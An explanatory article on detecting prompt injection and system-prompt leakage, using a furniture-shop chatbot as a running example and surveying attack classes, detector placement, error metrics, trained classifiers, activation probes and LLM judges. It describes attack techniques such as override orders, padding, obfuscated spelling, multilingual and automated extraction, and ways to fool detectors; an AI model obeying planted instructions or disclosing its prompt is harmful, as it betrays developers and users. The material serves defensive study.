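# Detecting prompt injection and system-prompt leakage with automated LLM checks

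## What are prompt injection and system-prompt leakage?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), in which the attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of the developer or user. System-prompt leakage is the unauthorised disclosure of the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's messages and usually hides from the user. The two often occur together because an attacker who can control a model's behaviour can also tell it to repeat its system prompt.

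Developers try to catch prompt injection and system-prompt leakage with detectors, which are automated checks that label a text or conversation as an attack or as benign. Some detectors are rule-based filters, which search for fixed patterns such as a particular phrase. Others are trained classifiers, usually small models that have learned from labelled examples to give each text an attack score. A third kind, the LLM judge, is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether a text contains an attack.

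### One stream of text

For example, an online garden furniture shop might run a chat assistant. The assistant's developer has written a system prompt that sets its tone and explains the returns policy. The prompt also contains a confidential rule that allows the assistant to offer 15 per cent off to a customer who is about to abandon an order, but forbids it from telling anyone that the rule exists.

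When a customer asks about a bench, the model receives far more than that question. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the model's context, meaning everything it reads before it replies, contains system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and tool outputs. For *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) built a small assistant that answers questions about stored documents. Their application fills a template with the system instructions, then a description of the available tools, then the user's message, and sends the result to the model. The model returns either an answer or a formatted request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the application runs it, appends the result to the same text and sends everything again, until the model gives a final answer.

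In the shop, the tool might fetch the bench's product page along with its customer reviews. The model's input is then one continuous text written partly by the developer, partly by the customer and partly by strangers who left reviews.

Nothing in that text reliably establishes whose instructions the model should follow. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains this problem by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a username, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database engine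 never interprets the data as a command, whatever the attacker typed.

A language model has no such separation. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one from all the text so far. David C points out that no stage of this process has a separate channel for instructions. Gakh and Bahsi add that instructions and data in a prompt share the syntax of human language, and that models tend to follow instructions wherever they appear.

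Developers can narrow the gap by training a model to give priority to the system prompt or by marking retrieved text as data. David C regards all such measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, and thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be prevented as completely as SQL injection can be. Willison (2022) had earlier hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query, with instructions and data in separate slots, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the blog post that popularised the attack's name. In an April 2023 update, Willison called this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), the security researcher Ariel Fogel similarly says that models process their inputs as one sequence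 of tokens, with no reliable way to enforce different levels of privilege within it.

Models do not obey every planted instruction, and some resist far more attacks than others. But without a guarantee that a model will keep instructions and data apart, developers have reason to add a check outside it.

### Injection, leakage and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the attack into the application. A customer of the furniture shop might pose as the management and write that every order now qualifies for the discount.

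An indirect injection reaches the model through something it reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email, a document or a tool result. The attacker needs no access to the assistant. For example, a rival manufacturer could post a review of the bench containing a line that tells the model to recommend a different product. A customer who then asks about the bench has typed nothing suspicious, and both the customer and the shop are victims. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, where a candidate uses text that a human reader would not notice to tell the system to approve the application.

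Nayan and colleagues count a disclosure as leakage whether it reproduces the protected instructions word for word, nearly word for word, or only in meaning, and whether it takes one query or several. For example, the shop's assistant might quote the discount rule exactly, or explain in different words that hesitant customers can expect 15 per cent off. Both responses do the shop the same damage, but a check that compares strings of text would find only the quotation.

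Researchers disagree on how leakage relates to injection. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, divides prompt injection into two forms: goal hijacking, which replaces the application's task with another, and prompt leaking, which discloses the system prompt. Nayan and colleagues treat extracting the system prompt as a separate objective that may or may not involve injection techniques. Their usage fits detection better because leakage is an outcome, injection is a means, and either can occur without the other. A customer may obtain the discount rule just by asking for it, and a successful injection may change the price of a bench without disclosing any of the prompt.

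Jailbreaking is a separate kind of attack, which Nayan and colleagues define as an attempt to bypass a model's behavioural or safety restrictions. Someone who uses the shop's assistant to obtain dangerous instructions that the model's maker trained it to refuse is jailbreaking the model, and the shop's own rules hardly matter. The survey instead distinguishes the attacks by their disguise. A jailbreak presents a malicious request as benign, while an injection presents user input as a system-level instruction. In practice, attackers use techniques from one kind of attack in the other, and Nayan and colleagues stress that success at one objective does not establish success at another. Similarly, a detector that catches one kind of attack may miss another. Several products screen for injection, jailbreaks and harmful content at once, but a filter built for harmful content has little basis for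 flagging a message that tries to extract a furniture discount, because the message contains nothing harmful in the ordinary sense.

### Origins, and the OWASP list

The attack became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's model GPT-3 abandoned a translation task because the text it was given to translate contained a conflicting instruction. Willison wrote about them the next day, proposed the name "prompt injection" and traced the weakness to how developers building applications on GPT-3 joined their own instructions and the user's input into one string. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection".

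Leakage appeared at the same time. Willison's post showed GPT-3 returning the full prompt of a toy translation service. A recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Within days of the post, users got the bot to disclose its initial instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work. In one of the earliest academic studies, also published in 2022, Perez and Ribeiro examined prompt leaking as one of the aims of injection.

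Willison's post also records the first proposals to detect the attack with more AI, and an objection to them. A detector that is a language model also reads the attacker's text, so it can be attacked the same way. Marco Buono constructed an example in which the injected text included instructions for the detector and got it to report "no injection".

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, first released a list of the top security risks for LLM applications in 2023, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Prompt injection has ranked first ever since. The 2025 edition added system prompt leakage in seventh place. The current edition, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). It replaces the leakage entry with a broader one, "hidden context exposure", in eighth place. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates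 top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, hidden context can include system prompts, developer instructions, policy information and tool schemas (the descriptions that tell a model how to call a tool), if the application supplies them to the model and does not intend them for users.

Prompt injection's top ranking rests more on expert judgement than on recorded harm. OWASP (2026) announced in September that the 2026 edition also draws on thousands of real incidents, but by raw incident counts prompt injection would not make the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight injection hard, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the counts also fit the simpler explanation that damaging injections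 have so far been uncommon.

How much a leak matters is also open to argument. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the entry from the previous edition, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret, use it as a security control, or put passwords or keys in it. The entry gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose system prompt states the daily transaction limit. If an attacker can exceed the limit after reading about it, the fault lies in leaving enforcement to the model. OWASP adds that attackers will almost certainly be able to work out many of a prompt's rules just by using the application. At the furniture shop, for example, a customer who hesitates twice at the checkout and receives an offer each time has learned the discount rule without sending any message that a detector should flag.

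However, Gakh and Bahsi point out that a leaked prompt lets an attacker copy the application or plan further attacks on it. Developers also put sensitive material in prompts. Yang, Zeng and colleagues obtained system prompts from over 80 per cent of 1,200 public applications, and some of the prompts contained access keys (*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, 2026). Telling the model not to reveal secrets gives weak protection. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes an audit of the text models in the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. The auditors placed a secret in the system prompt with an explicit instruction to protect it, and extracted it from 296 of 363 models. They caution that a planted test secret may not behave like genuinely sensitive data, and that the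 figure is not an estimate for models in general.

The two positions are compatible. A developer who follows OWASP's advice and has the checkout software cap every discount loses little when the prompt leaks, so a leak detector is a second line of defence. Many developers have not followed that advice, and for their applications the detector may be the only defence.

### Attack classes and the traces they leave

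Gakh and Bahsi sort attempts to extract a system prompt into five classes. Work on longer conversations, automated attacks and planted documents adds three more. For a detector, the important difference between these classes is the trace each leaves in the text.

The simplest attack is a plain request, in which the attacker tells the assistant to reveal its instructions or asks about some part of them. The subject matter is a clue, because shoppers seldom ask how an assistant's instructions are worded. But Nayan and colleagues note that a question about "guidelines" is not malicious in itself, and a customer asking about the shop's rules on returns uses much the same vocabulary.

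An attacker can also precede the plain request with an order to disregard all earlier instructions, including any to keep the prompt confidential. Such orders use recognisable wording, so they are the natural target of rule-based filters. David C is wary of such filters because attackers can rephrase an order in endless ways.

Attackers may also demand that the model begin its reply with a phrase of agreement. Each token a model writes depends on the tokens before it, so a refusal becomes less likely after such an opening. The demand is visible in the user's message. If the attack works, the phrase also appears at the start of the reply, where a second check could look for it.

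In a padding attack, the attacker inserts a long run of repeated characters to push the developer's instructions further from the request. This exploits models' tendency to give more weight to the latest text. Padding makes the message long and repetitive, which a program can measure without understanding what it says.

An attacker can disguise the spelling of words by replacing letters with similar-looking digits or symbols. The words no longer match a stored pattern, though the model can still read them, but a detector can pick up the unusual characters. Switching to another language can also defeat a stored pattern, and it leaves no unusual characters to detect. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, 170 of 300 successful extractions (a total that includes four from models added late) involved a language other than English. Testing a detector only on English attacks therefore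 leaves out a large share of the attacks that work.

Attackers can combine these techniques. Gakh and Bahsi prepared eleven groups of attack samples to compare detection tools, and six of the groups mix two or more techniques.

Extraction attempts spread over several turns are harder to catch because no single message has to contain a decisive sign. A customer might ask what the assistant can help with, then what it has to consider when someone hesitates, then for more precise wording. Nayan and colleagues look at how the messages relate to each other, because an extraction attempt tends to return to the same subject in slightly altered form. The main difficulty is telling such an attempt apart from a customer who rewords a question about delivery three times because the answers were unclear. Nayan and colleagues also acknowledge that the steps of an iterative attack need not resemble one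 another.

Some attackers generate their queries automatically. PLeak, one of the systems that Nayan and colleagues describe, searches for effective queries on shadow models, which are stand-ins for the target under the attacker's control, and then uses those queries on the real application. LeakAgent uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it for successful leaks. Because these methods select queries for their success, the queries have no characteristic wording and may look nothing like the human-written attacks on which a developer trained a classifier. If the attacker runs the search against the live application, the stream of related attempts is also evidence of the attack.

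Planted instructions that read like ordinary business notes leave the faintest traces. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) studied them in synthetic financial reports, legal contracts and general documents. The planted passage uses the vocabulary of the surrounding text and states the attacker's preferred conclusion authoritatively, without any order to ignore anything or any strange characters. In the shop, it could be a supplier's note in a product file that says, in the usual dry style, that a certain bench always sells at a reduced price. A detector that looks at wording has almost nothing to find. The remaining sign is a mismatch between the passage and the rest of the document, or between the claim and its source's authority to make it.

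In 91 of the 141 successful attacks that Pai analysed, the model's output had the same form as a legitimate conclusion, so these attacks would also have been hard to detect by checking the reply. This class is also a borderline case of injection, because a passage that merely asserts something false is close to plain disinformation, which misleads human readers too. Pai counts it as injection because the attacker plants the passage to steer the model towards a chosen output.

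### Where a detector can sit

A developer can run a check on the user's input, retrieved content, the model's reply, or the whole session.

Checking user input can stop an attack before the model processes it, and requires no access to the system prompt or the model's internals. This check suits attacks that use plain requests, orders to disregard earlier instructions, padding or disguised spelling. It can't catch an instruction in a product review that the model retrieves, because the review isn't part of the user's message.

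To catch instructions planted in retrieved content, the developer needs a check that reads documents, web pages and tool results before they enter the context. This is harder than checking user queries because the planted text may be one sentence in a long, otherwise useful document, and blocking the document deprives the user of the rest. Many detectors don't check retrieved content. AdvGuard, built by Nayan and colleagues, monitors only the stream of user queries, and they place attacks delivered through documents or tools outside its scope.

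A check on the reply is useful for detecting leakage because it can look for the disclosed text itself, however the attacker asked for it. It can compare the reply with the system prompt, or search for a canary word, a random string that the developer planted in the prompt and that should never appear in an answer. OWASP's 2025 entry recommends an independent check of the output over prompt instructions that tell the model how to behave. Against injection, however, a check on the reply may run too late. In Poireault's report, Fogel warns that an injection into an agent (a model that can act through tools) may set off a chain of real actions. If the shop's assistant can issue refunds, a check that reads only the final message to the customer is too late to stop one, so the developer would also have to inspect the tool requests.

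The last position is the whole session. The detector keeps a record of earlier messages and judges them together, which is the only way to catch an extraction that no single message reveals. The application must store the messages, track which conversation each belongs to, and limit the length of the record. AdvGuard keeps a limited history for each session, and Nayan and colleagues do not claim that it catches attackers who split their questions among several accounts.

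### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose the furniture shop receives 10,000 messages in a month, 100 of them are attacks, and its detector produces the following invented results.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign messages | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2 per cent. Although both figures look good, only 90 of the 288 alarms are correct, which is a precision of about 31 per cent. The other alarms, more than two thirds of the total, flag ordinary customers.

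F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the shop, F1 is 0.46. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything when attacks are this rare. In the shop, flagging everything would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.01 and an F1 of about 0.02.

Published precision and F1 scores are easy to misread because they depend on how common attacks are among the messages. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign messages, the same detector, still with 90 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false-positive rate, would raise 900 correct alarms and 20 false ones. Its precision would rise to 98 per cent and its F1 to 0.94. Many test sets contain a far larger share of attacks than any shop would meet. Gakh and Bahsi's has 11,000 attacks and 1,000 benign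 prompts, so a detector that flagged everything in it would have an F1 of about 0.96. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the share of attacks, so they are safer to carry over from a test to a working application, provided that the attacks and benign messages are of a similar kind in both.

Results also depend on whether each message or each session counts as one item. If an attacker spreads an extraction over ten messages and the detector flags only the last, recall is 10 per cent by message and 100 per cent by session.

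Most trained classifiers give a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms on customers' messages but lets more attacks through. The table describes the shop's detector at only one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curve covers all thresholds by plotting recall against the false-positive rate. The area under this curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text (ties count as half). A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5.

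AUROC is useful for comparing detectors whose makers chose different thresholds. But it also averages over thresholds that no shop would use, such as one that blocks half of all customers. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely in recall at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and that recall is usually more informative for a developer.

All these measures concern the detector's verdicts. The attack success rate, by contrast, is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal with the defences in place. If the shop's detector misses ten of 100 attacks and the model refuses six of those ten, four succeed, and the attack success rate is 4 per cent. A low rate can therefore be due to the model as well as the detector, so a test needs a baseline without the detector to show how much the detector contributes.

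Without a defence, how often injected instructions succeed depends on the model and the type of attack. Pai ran 90 trials of each kind of attack on three models that are now well behind the frontier, and used another language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded. With no defence in place, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the explicit override orders but 14.4 per cent of the camouflaged notes. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed 38.9 per cent of the explicit orders and 21.1 per cent of the camouflaged notes. A detector that catches only explicit orders would therefore have prevented no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, but could have prevented many on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

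## How do trained classifiers and internal probes detect an injection?

Trained classifiers that anyone can download include Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard from academic researchers, and a classifier from the security company Protect AI. All three use only the text, while an activation probe uses the numbers a language model computes as it processes the text.

### From labelled examples to a score

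To build a classifier, a developer first collects texts and labels each one as benign or as an attack. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta combined public collections of web text, ordinary prompts and known attacks with injections it had generated and data from its own attacks on earlier versions (*Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* model card). For PIGuard, originally named InjecGuard, Li and Liu (*InjecGuard*, 2024) used 61,089 benign texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. Those datasets contained few attacks hidden in formats such as emails and spreadsheets, so Li and Liu generated 435 more samples.

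The developer then takes a small text encoder, a language model that turns text into numbers but doesn't generate any text. All three classifiers use versions of Microsoft's DeBERTa, which has already learned general patterns of language. Protect AI's version has 184 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while chat models usually have billions.

For each text, the classifier computes one raw number for "attack", a, and one for "benign", b. A standard formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

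score = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If a is 2 and b is −1, the score is about 0.95. Training penalises wrong scores, usually by −ln(score) for an attack and −ln(1 − score) for a benign text. The penalty is therefore 0.11 for an attack that scores 0.9 and 2.3 for one that scores 0.1. The training program adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the total penalty.

In Meta's developer documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions scores 1.000. Most texts are less clear-cut, so the verdict depends on the threshold. Choosing the more likely label is the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

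A classifier's training penalty can greatly affect its recall at strict thresholds. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 with an extra penalty that discourages the model from fitting its benign training examples too closely. Meta credits this penalty for raising recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate from 21.2 per cent in the first version to 97.5 per cent in the second. AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. However, Meta measured this on a private set of jailbreaks, so the result does not show how well the model finds instructions hidden in documents.

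These classifiers are fast because they are small and process the text in a single pass, while a chat model generates its verdict token by token. Li and Liu measured 15 milliseconds per input for their classifier and 7.9 seconds for GPT-4o, although the GPT-4o figure includes the network round trip to OpenAI's servers.

The small encoder also has a short context window. Prompt Guard 2 accepts up to 512 tokens, a few hundred words of English, and Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel. The sample code on Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* cuts the text off after 512 tokens, so a developer who copies it unchanged leaves the rest of a long document unchecked.

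Splitting a document into segments can cause more false alarms, because one flagged segment is normally enough to flag the whole document. If a detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of segments and its errors are independent, it will flag about a third of clean documents that have 20 segments. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a rise of this size when they tested InjecGuard. It flagged at most 2 per cent of the clean texts in four datasets of short texts but 33 per cent of clean stories, some of them thousands of words long. The later PIGuard release flagged none of the stories, so a better classifier can largely avoid the problem.

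A high score means only that a text resembles what the developer labelled as an attack. Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to flag explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful or likely to work. The first version also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. The camouflaged business notes that Pai studied contain no explicit override, so they fall outside Prompt Guard 2's definition of an attack. Protect AI's classifier covers only English injections, and the company advises against running it on system prompts, where it produces false positives.

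According to *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), developers mostly release classifiers like these as downloads and report near-perfect scores for them. Protect AI reports that its classifier was 99.93 per cent accurate on its evaluation set and 95.25 per cent accurate on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training. Together with the precision and recall on the same model card, the second figure implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the benign prompts.

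### Over-defence

Many of these false alarms come from over-defence, which Li and Liu define as a classifier's tendency to label benign sentences as malicious when they contain words that are common in injections. In their example, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. Protect AI's classifier put most of its weight on the word "ignore" and flagged the question. It could also flag a customer of the furniture shop who asks whether to ignore the care label on a cushion.

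The classifier makes this mistake because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label. If "ignore" appears mostly in attacks, the classifier can reduce its training error by relying on that word, without working out what the writer wants. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, isolated this effect by inserting a single word into benign prompts. A word typical of attacks raised false refusals by up to 50 per cent, while a random technical term of similar length did not. They tested separate classifiers and language models fine-tuned to resist injection.

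To measure over-defence, Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in benign text, then had GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers remove the irrelevant ones, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words. The table below shows false-positive rates and recall calculated from Li and Liu's accuracy figures.

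| Detector | False positives on NotInject | False positives on other benign text | Recall on attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |

Prompt Guard 1 caught nearly every attack, but only by flagging most of its inputs. It may have flagged so many partly because its label for unintended instructions is broad.

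InjecGuard's lower rate comes from a training method that Li and Liu call "Mitigating Over-defense for Free". They first trained a classifier, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an injection, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 benign texts using random combinations of the flagged tokens. Li and Liu added these to the training data and trained a new classifier from scratch.

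Retraining the classifier from scratch lowered false positives on NotInject from 35.7 to 12.7 per cent and slightly raised recall, while further training of the biased classifier lowered them only to 31.9 per cent. An established method for removing such biases achieved nearly the same false-positive rate as retraining from scratch, but lowered recall by about ten percentage points. Li and Liu later renamed the detector *PIGuard* because of licensing issues, according to its download page. The published version of the research is Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), *PIGuard*.

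NotInject probably overstates how well the method works. Li and Liu did not train on the test set, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the 1,000 extra training texts, using the same prompt. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) did not test PIGuard, but they trained their own detectors with extra benign examples that resembled attacks. False alarms almost disappeared on similar purpose-made texts but remained common on security-related prompts from public collections. One detector with an F1 above 0.98 on the standard test wrongly flagged about a third of those prompts.

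Changing the threshold also failed to give any of the detectors that Shire and Kim trained both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent or less on the public prompts. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke errors, so a furniture shop should expect far fewer false alarms. A software company's help desk has more reason to worry, because its customers routinely ask about overrides and system settings.

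### Reading a model's internal state

A language model processes text through a series of layers. It keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and each layer adds its result to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream. The last token's vector is especially informative because it draws on all the earlier tokens and the model uses it to predict the next one.

PIShield, the activation probe that Zou and colleagues developed, uses this vector to check whether a document contains an instruction. Its premise is that retrieved text should contain only data, so an instruction in it is suspicious however politely the attacker words it. The application passes the document, without the developer's own instructions, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model whose internals anyone can inspect. PIShield takes the last token's vector at layer 14 and applies logistic regression,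 one of the simplest classifiers:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the vector, w is a list of learned weights, w·h is the sum of each number in the vector multiplied by its weight, and b is a learned constant. PIShield raises an alarm if the score exceeds 0.5. Training changes only w and b, not the language model.

Zou and colleagues trained the probe on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 that contained instructions. The clean texts came from Wikipedia and from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks for language models. The other half were mostly clean texts with Alpaca instructions inserted, plus some instructions on their own. These were ordinary requests, such as one to summarise a passage, so the training data gave the probe little attack vocabulary to learn. They trained a classifier at every layer, tested each on a held-out fifth of the data, and kept the most accurate.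 When they tried a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions, no layer worked well. This supports their view that the probe relies on the model's ability to recognise instructions.

The same premise limits where PIShield can be used. Customers' messages to the furniture shop are mostly instructions ("show me the oak benches"), so the probe is better suited to retrieved documents than to user input. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions in documents can also cause false positives. For example, the probe might flag an assembly guide that tells the reader to tighten the bolts.

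In the researchers' tests, PIShield wrongly flagged an average of 0.5 per cent of clean texts across six datasets and missed an average of 1.4 per cent of attacks across eight. Its worst results were 2 per cent false positives on a set of long documents and 6 per cent missed attacks on TaskTracker, a varied collection of injections. PIGuard wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of clean texts but caught only 29.8 per cent of attacks. Prompt Guard 1 caught 91.3 per cent of attacks but wrongly flagged 40.3 per cent of clean texts. PIShield took 33 milliseconds per text, compared with about 12 milliseconds for Prompt Guard and one second for GPT-4o-mini prompted as a judge.

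These tests somewhat favour PIShield. Many of the attacks insert an unrelated everyday task into a document, and Zou and colleagues made their training data the same way. PIGuard missed only 3 per cent of attacks on TaskTracker, but Li and Liu had used TaskTracker data in training. Both detectors therefore did best on attacks like those in their training data. Protect AI's classifier caught only 24.1 per cent of attacks on average. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, also found it weak on another collection, where it caught just 8 per cent of indirect injections.

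Zou and colleagues also tested PIShield against an adaptive attacker with full access to the probe and to the model behind the application. The attacker used an automated search to find injections that would both escape detection and make the model give the attacker's chosen answer. PIShield missed 2 per cent of the resulting attacks on one dataset and none on three others. Zou and colleagues suggest that the two goals conflict, because text that controls the model more effectively also looks more like an instruction inside the model. They may be right, but a weak search could produce the same figures. The search ran for only 100 steps, and they do not report how many of the resulting attacks still controlled the model.

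### Presence and success

An injection can be present in a text without succeeding. If the shop's assistant ignores an instruction planted in a review, a detector that flags the review is still correct. But if the shop refuses to answer because of the flag, the customer loses a good reply.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, built a detector that predicts presence and success separately. It uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. For every head, BASIS looks at the weights from the last input token, just before the model starts to reply, and computes

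ρ = I ÷ (I + D)

where I is the total weight on the developer's instructions and D is the total weight on the user's message or retrieved data. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) If a head puts 0.3 of its weight on the instructions, 0.1 on the data and the rest on formatting tokens, ρ is 0.75. A lower value means that the head has shifted towards the data, where an injection would be.

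Two logistic regressions, the existence probe and the breach probe, use these ratios. Qin and colleagues trained the existence probe on clean texts and attacks. They trained the breach probe only on attacks, after running each one to see whether the model obeyed it. BASIS rejects an input only if both probes' scores exceed their thresholds.

In this test, the existence probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models, which ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The breach probe averaged 0.953 at separating successful attacks from failed ones. When Qin and colleagues used the existence score for the same task, AUROC fell to 0.707, so a detector's confidence that an injection is present is a poor guide to whether the injection will succeed.

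In practice, BASIS causes fewer needless refusals than other detectors. Qin and colleagues ran 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B while it classified the sentiment of texts. With the simplest system prompt, 322 of the attacks failed even without a detector. BASIS rejected 12.4 per cent of those failed attacks, while the other detectors, including Prompt Guard and Protect AI's classifier, rejected between 89 and 100 per cent. Of all the attacks, 1.6 per cent got past BASIS and succeeded. BASIS did worse on translation, where it rejected about 31 per cent of failed attacks on average across the six models.

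The training labels mattered more than having two probes. Qin and colleagues trained a single probe to predict whether an attack would succeed, counting clean texts as failures, and its AUROC of 0.949 was almost the same as the breach probe's. But predicting success also gives attackers a new target. In a small test with 50 samples, an automated search aimed at the breach probe raised the share of attacks that got past the probe and succeeded to 24 per cent.

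*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026) found that older probes also differ in whether they respond to the presence of an injection or to its success. Gupta and Tembey compared five methods on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, using 2,000 attacks per model. Another language model judged whether each reply followed the injected instruction, and it counted 800 successful attacks on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. They then compared successful and unsuccessful attacks separately with the same 1,000 benign texts.

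Besides PIShield, they tested Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention has moved from the user's task to the outside content. Role Confusion checks whether that content resembles a system message in the model's internal state. The exposure probe reads the model's internal state just before the reply and was developed to detect whether an AI agent has just received an injection from a tool. J-lens translates internal states into words and searches them for concepts such as "fraud". Gupta and Tembey's version of J-lens also reads the first tokens of the reply, so it cannot block an attack before the model starts to answer. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

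| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting failed attacks, and the other three were better at detecting successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model easily recognises and refuses a blatant injection, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace of recognition but influences the reply more.

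A single overall score hides this difference. PIShield had the best overall AUROC on Gemma, 0.935, compared with 0.707 for Attention Tracker. But 72 per cent of the attacks on Gemma had failed, and Attention Tracker did better on those that succeeded.

The study is less reliable as a ranking of the methods. Gupta and Tembey gave PIShield the whole prompt, including the user's task, so even the benign texts contained an instruction. They also trained it on 680 pairs of texts, far fewer than the 20,000 examples used originally. They acknowledge that successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording or length. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks were failed ones that they had strengthened with a single recipe, so the scores partly reflect how well each method detects that recipe. But the same split between the methods appeared on Qwen, where only 53 of the 800 successful attacks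 had been strengthened this way. Attention Tracker's lead may not carry over to long documents, since it flagged nearly every clean one in Zou and colleagues' tests.

### What access each method needs

Prompt Guard, Protect AI's classifier and PIGuard need only the text, so they can be used with any language model, including a commercial one available only through an API.

PIShield needs access to the internals of a language model, but not necessarily the one that answers the user. A company that rents a commercial model could run Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alongside it only to check documents. The Llama model is over 40 times the size of Protect AI's classifier, so it needs more powerful hardware.

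BASIS needs the attention weights of the model that will write the reply, along with a record of which tokens are instructions and which are data. The developer must also train it on attacks run against that model. Attention Tracker needs attention weights too, and Gupta and Tembey had to turn off a standard speed optimisation to obtain them. The furniture shop could use BASIS if it hosted an open-weight model, but not with a rented model whose internals it cannot inspect. Running PIShield on a second model would not replace BASIS, because the second model's internal state can indicate that a review contains an instruction but not whether the rented model would follow it.

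## How does a prompted language model judge an input?

An LLM judge needs no training on labelled attacks. The developer describes in ordinary language what counts as an attack and can change that definition by editing the instructions. But each check usually takes seconds instead of milliseconds, and because the judge is also a language model, text written by an attacker could manipulate it too.

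### One call to a judge

Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's assistant to summarise the reviews of a bench, and one review contains an instruction for the assistant to add a set of cushions to the basket. The shop's software can send the reviews to a judge. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) includes the complete prompts of such a judge.

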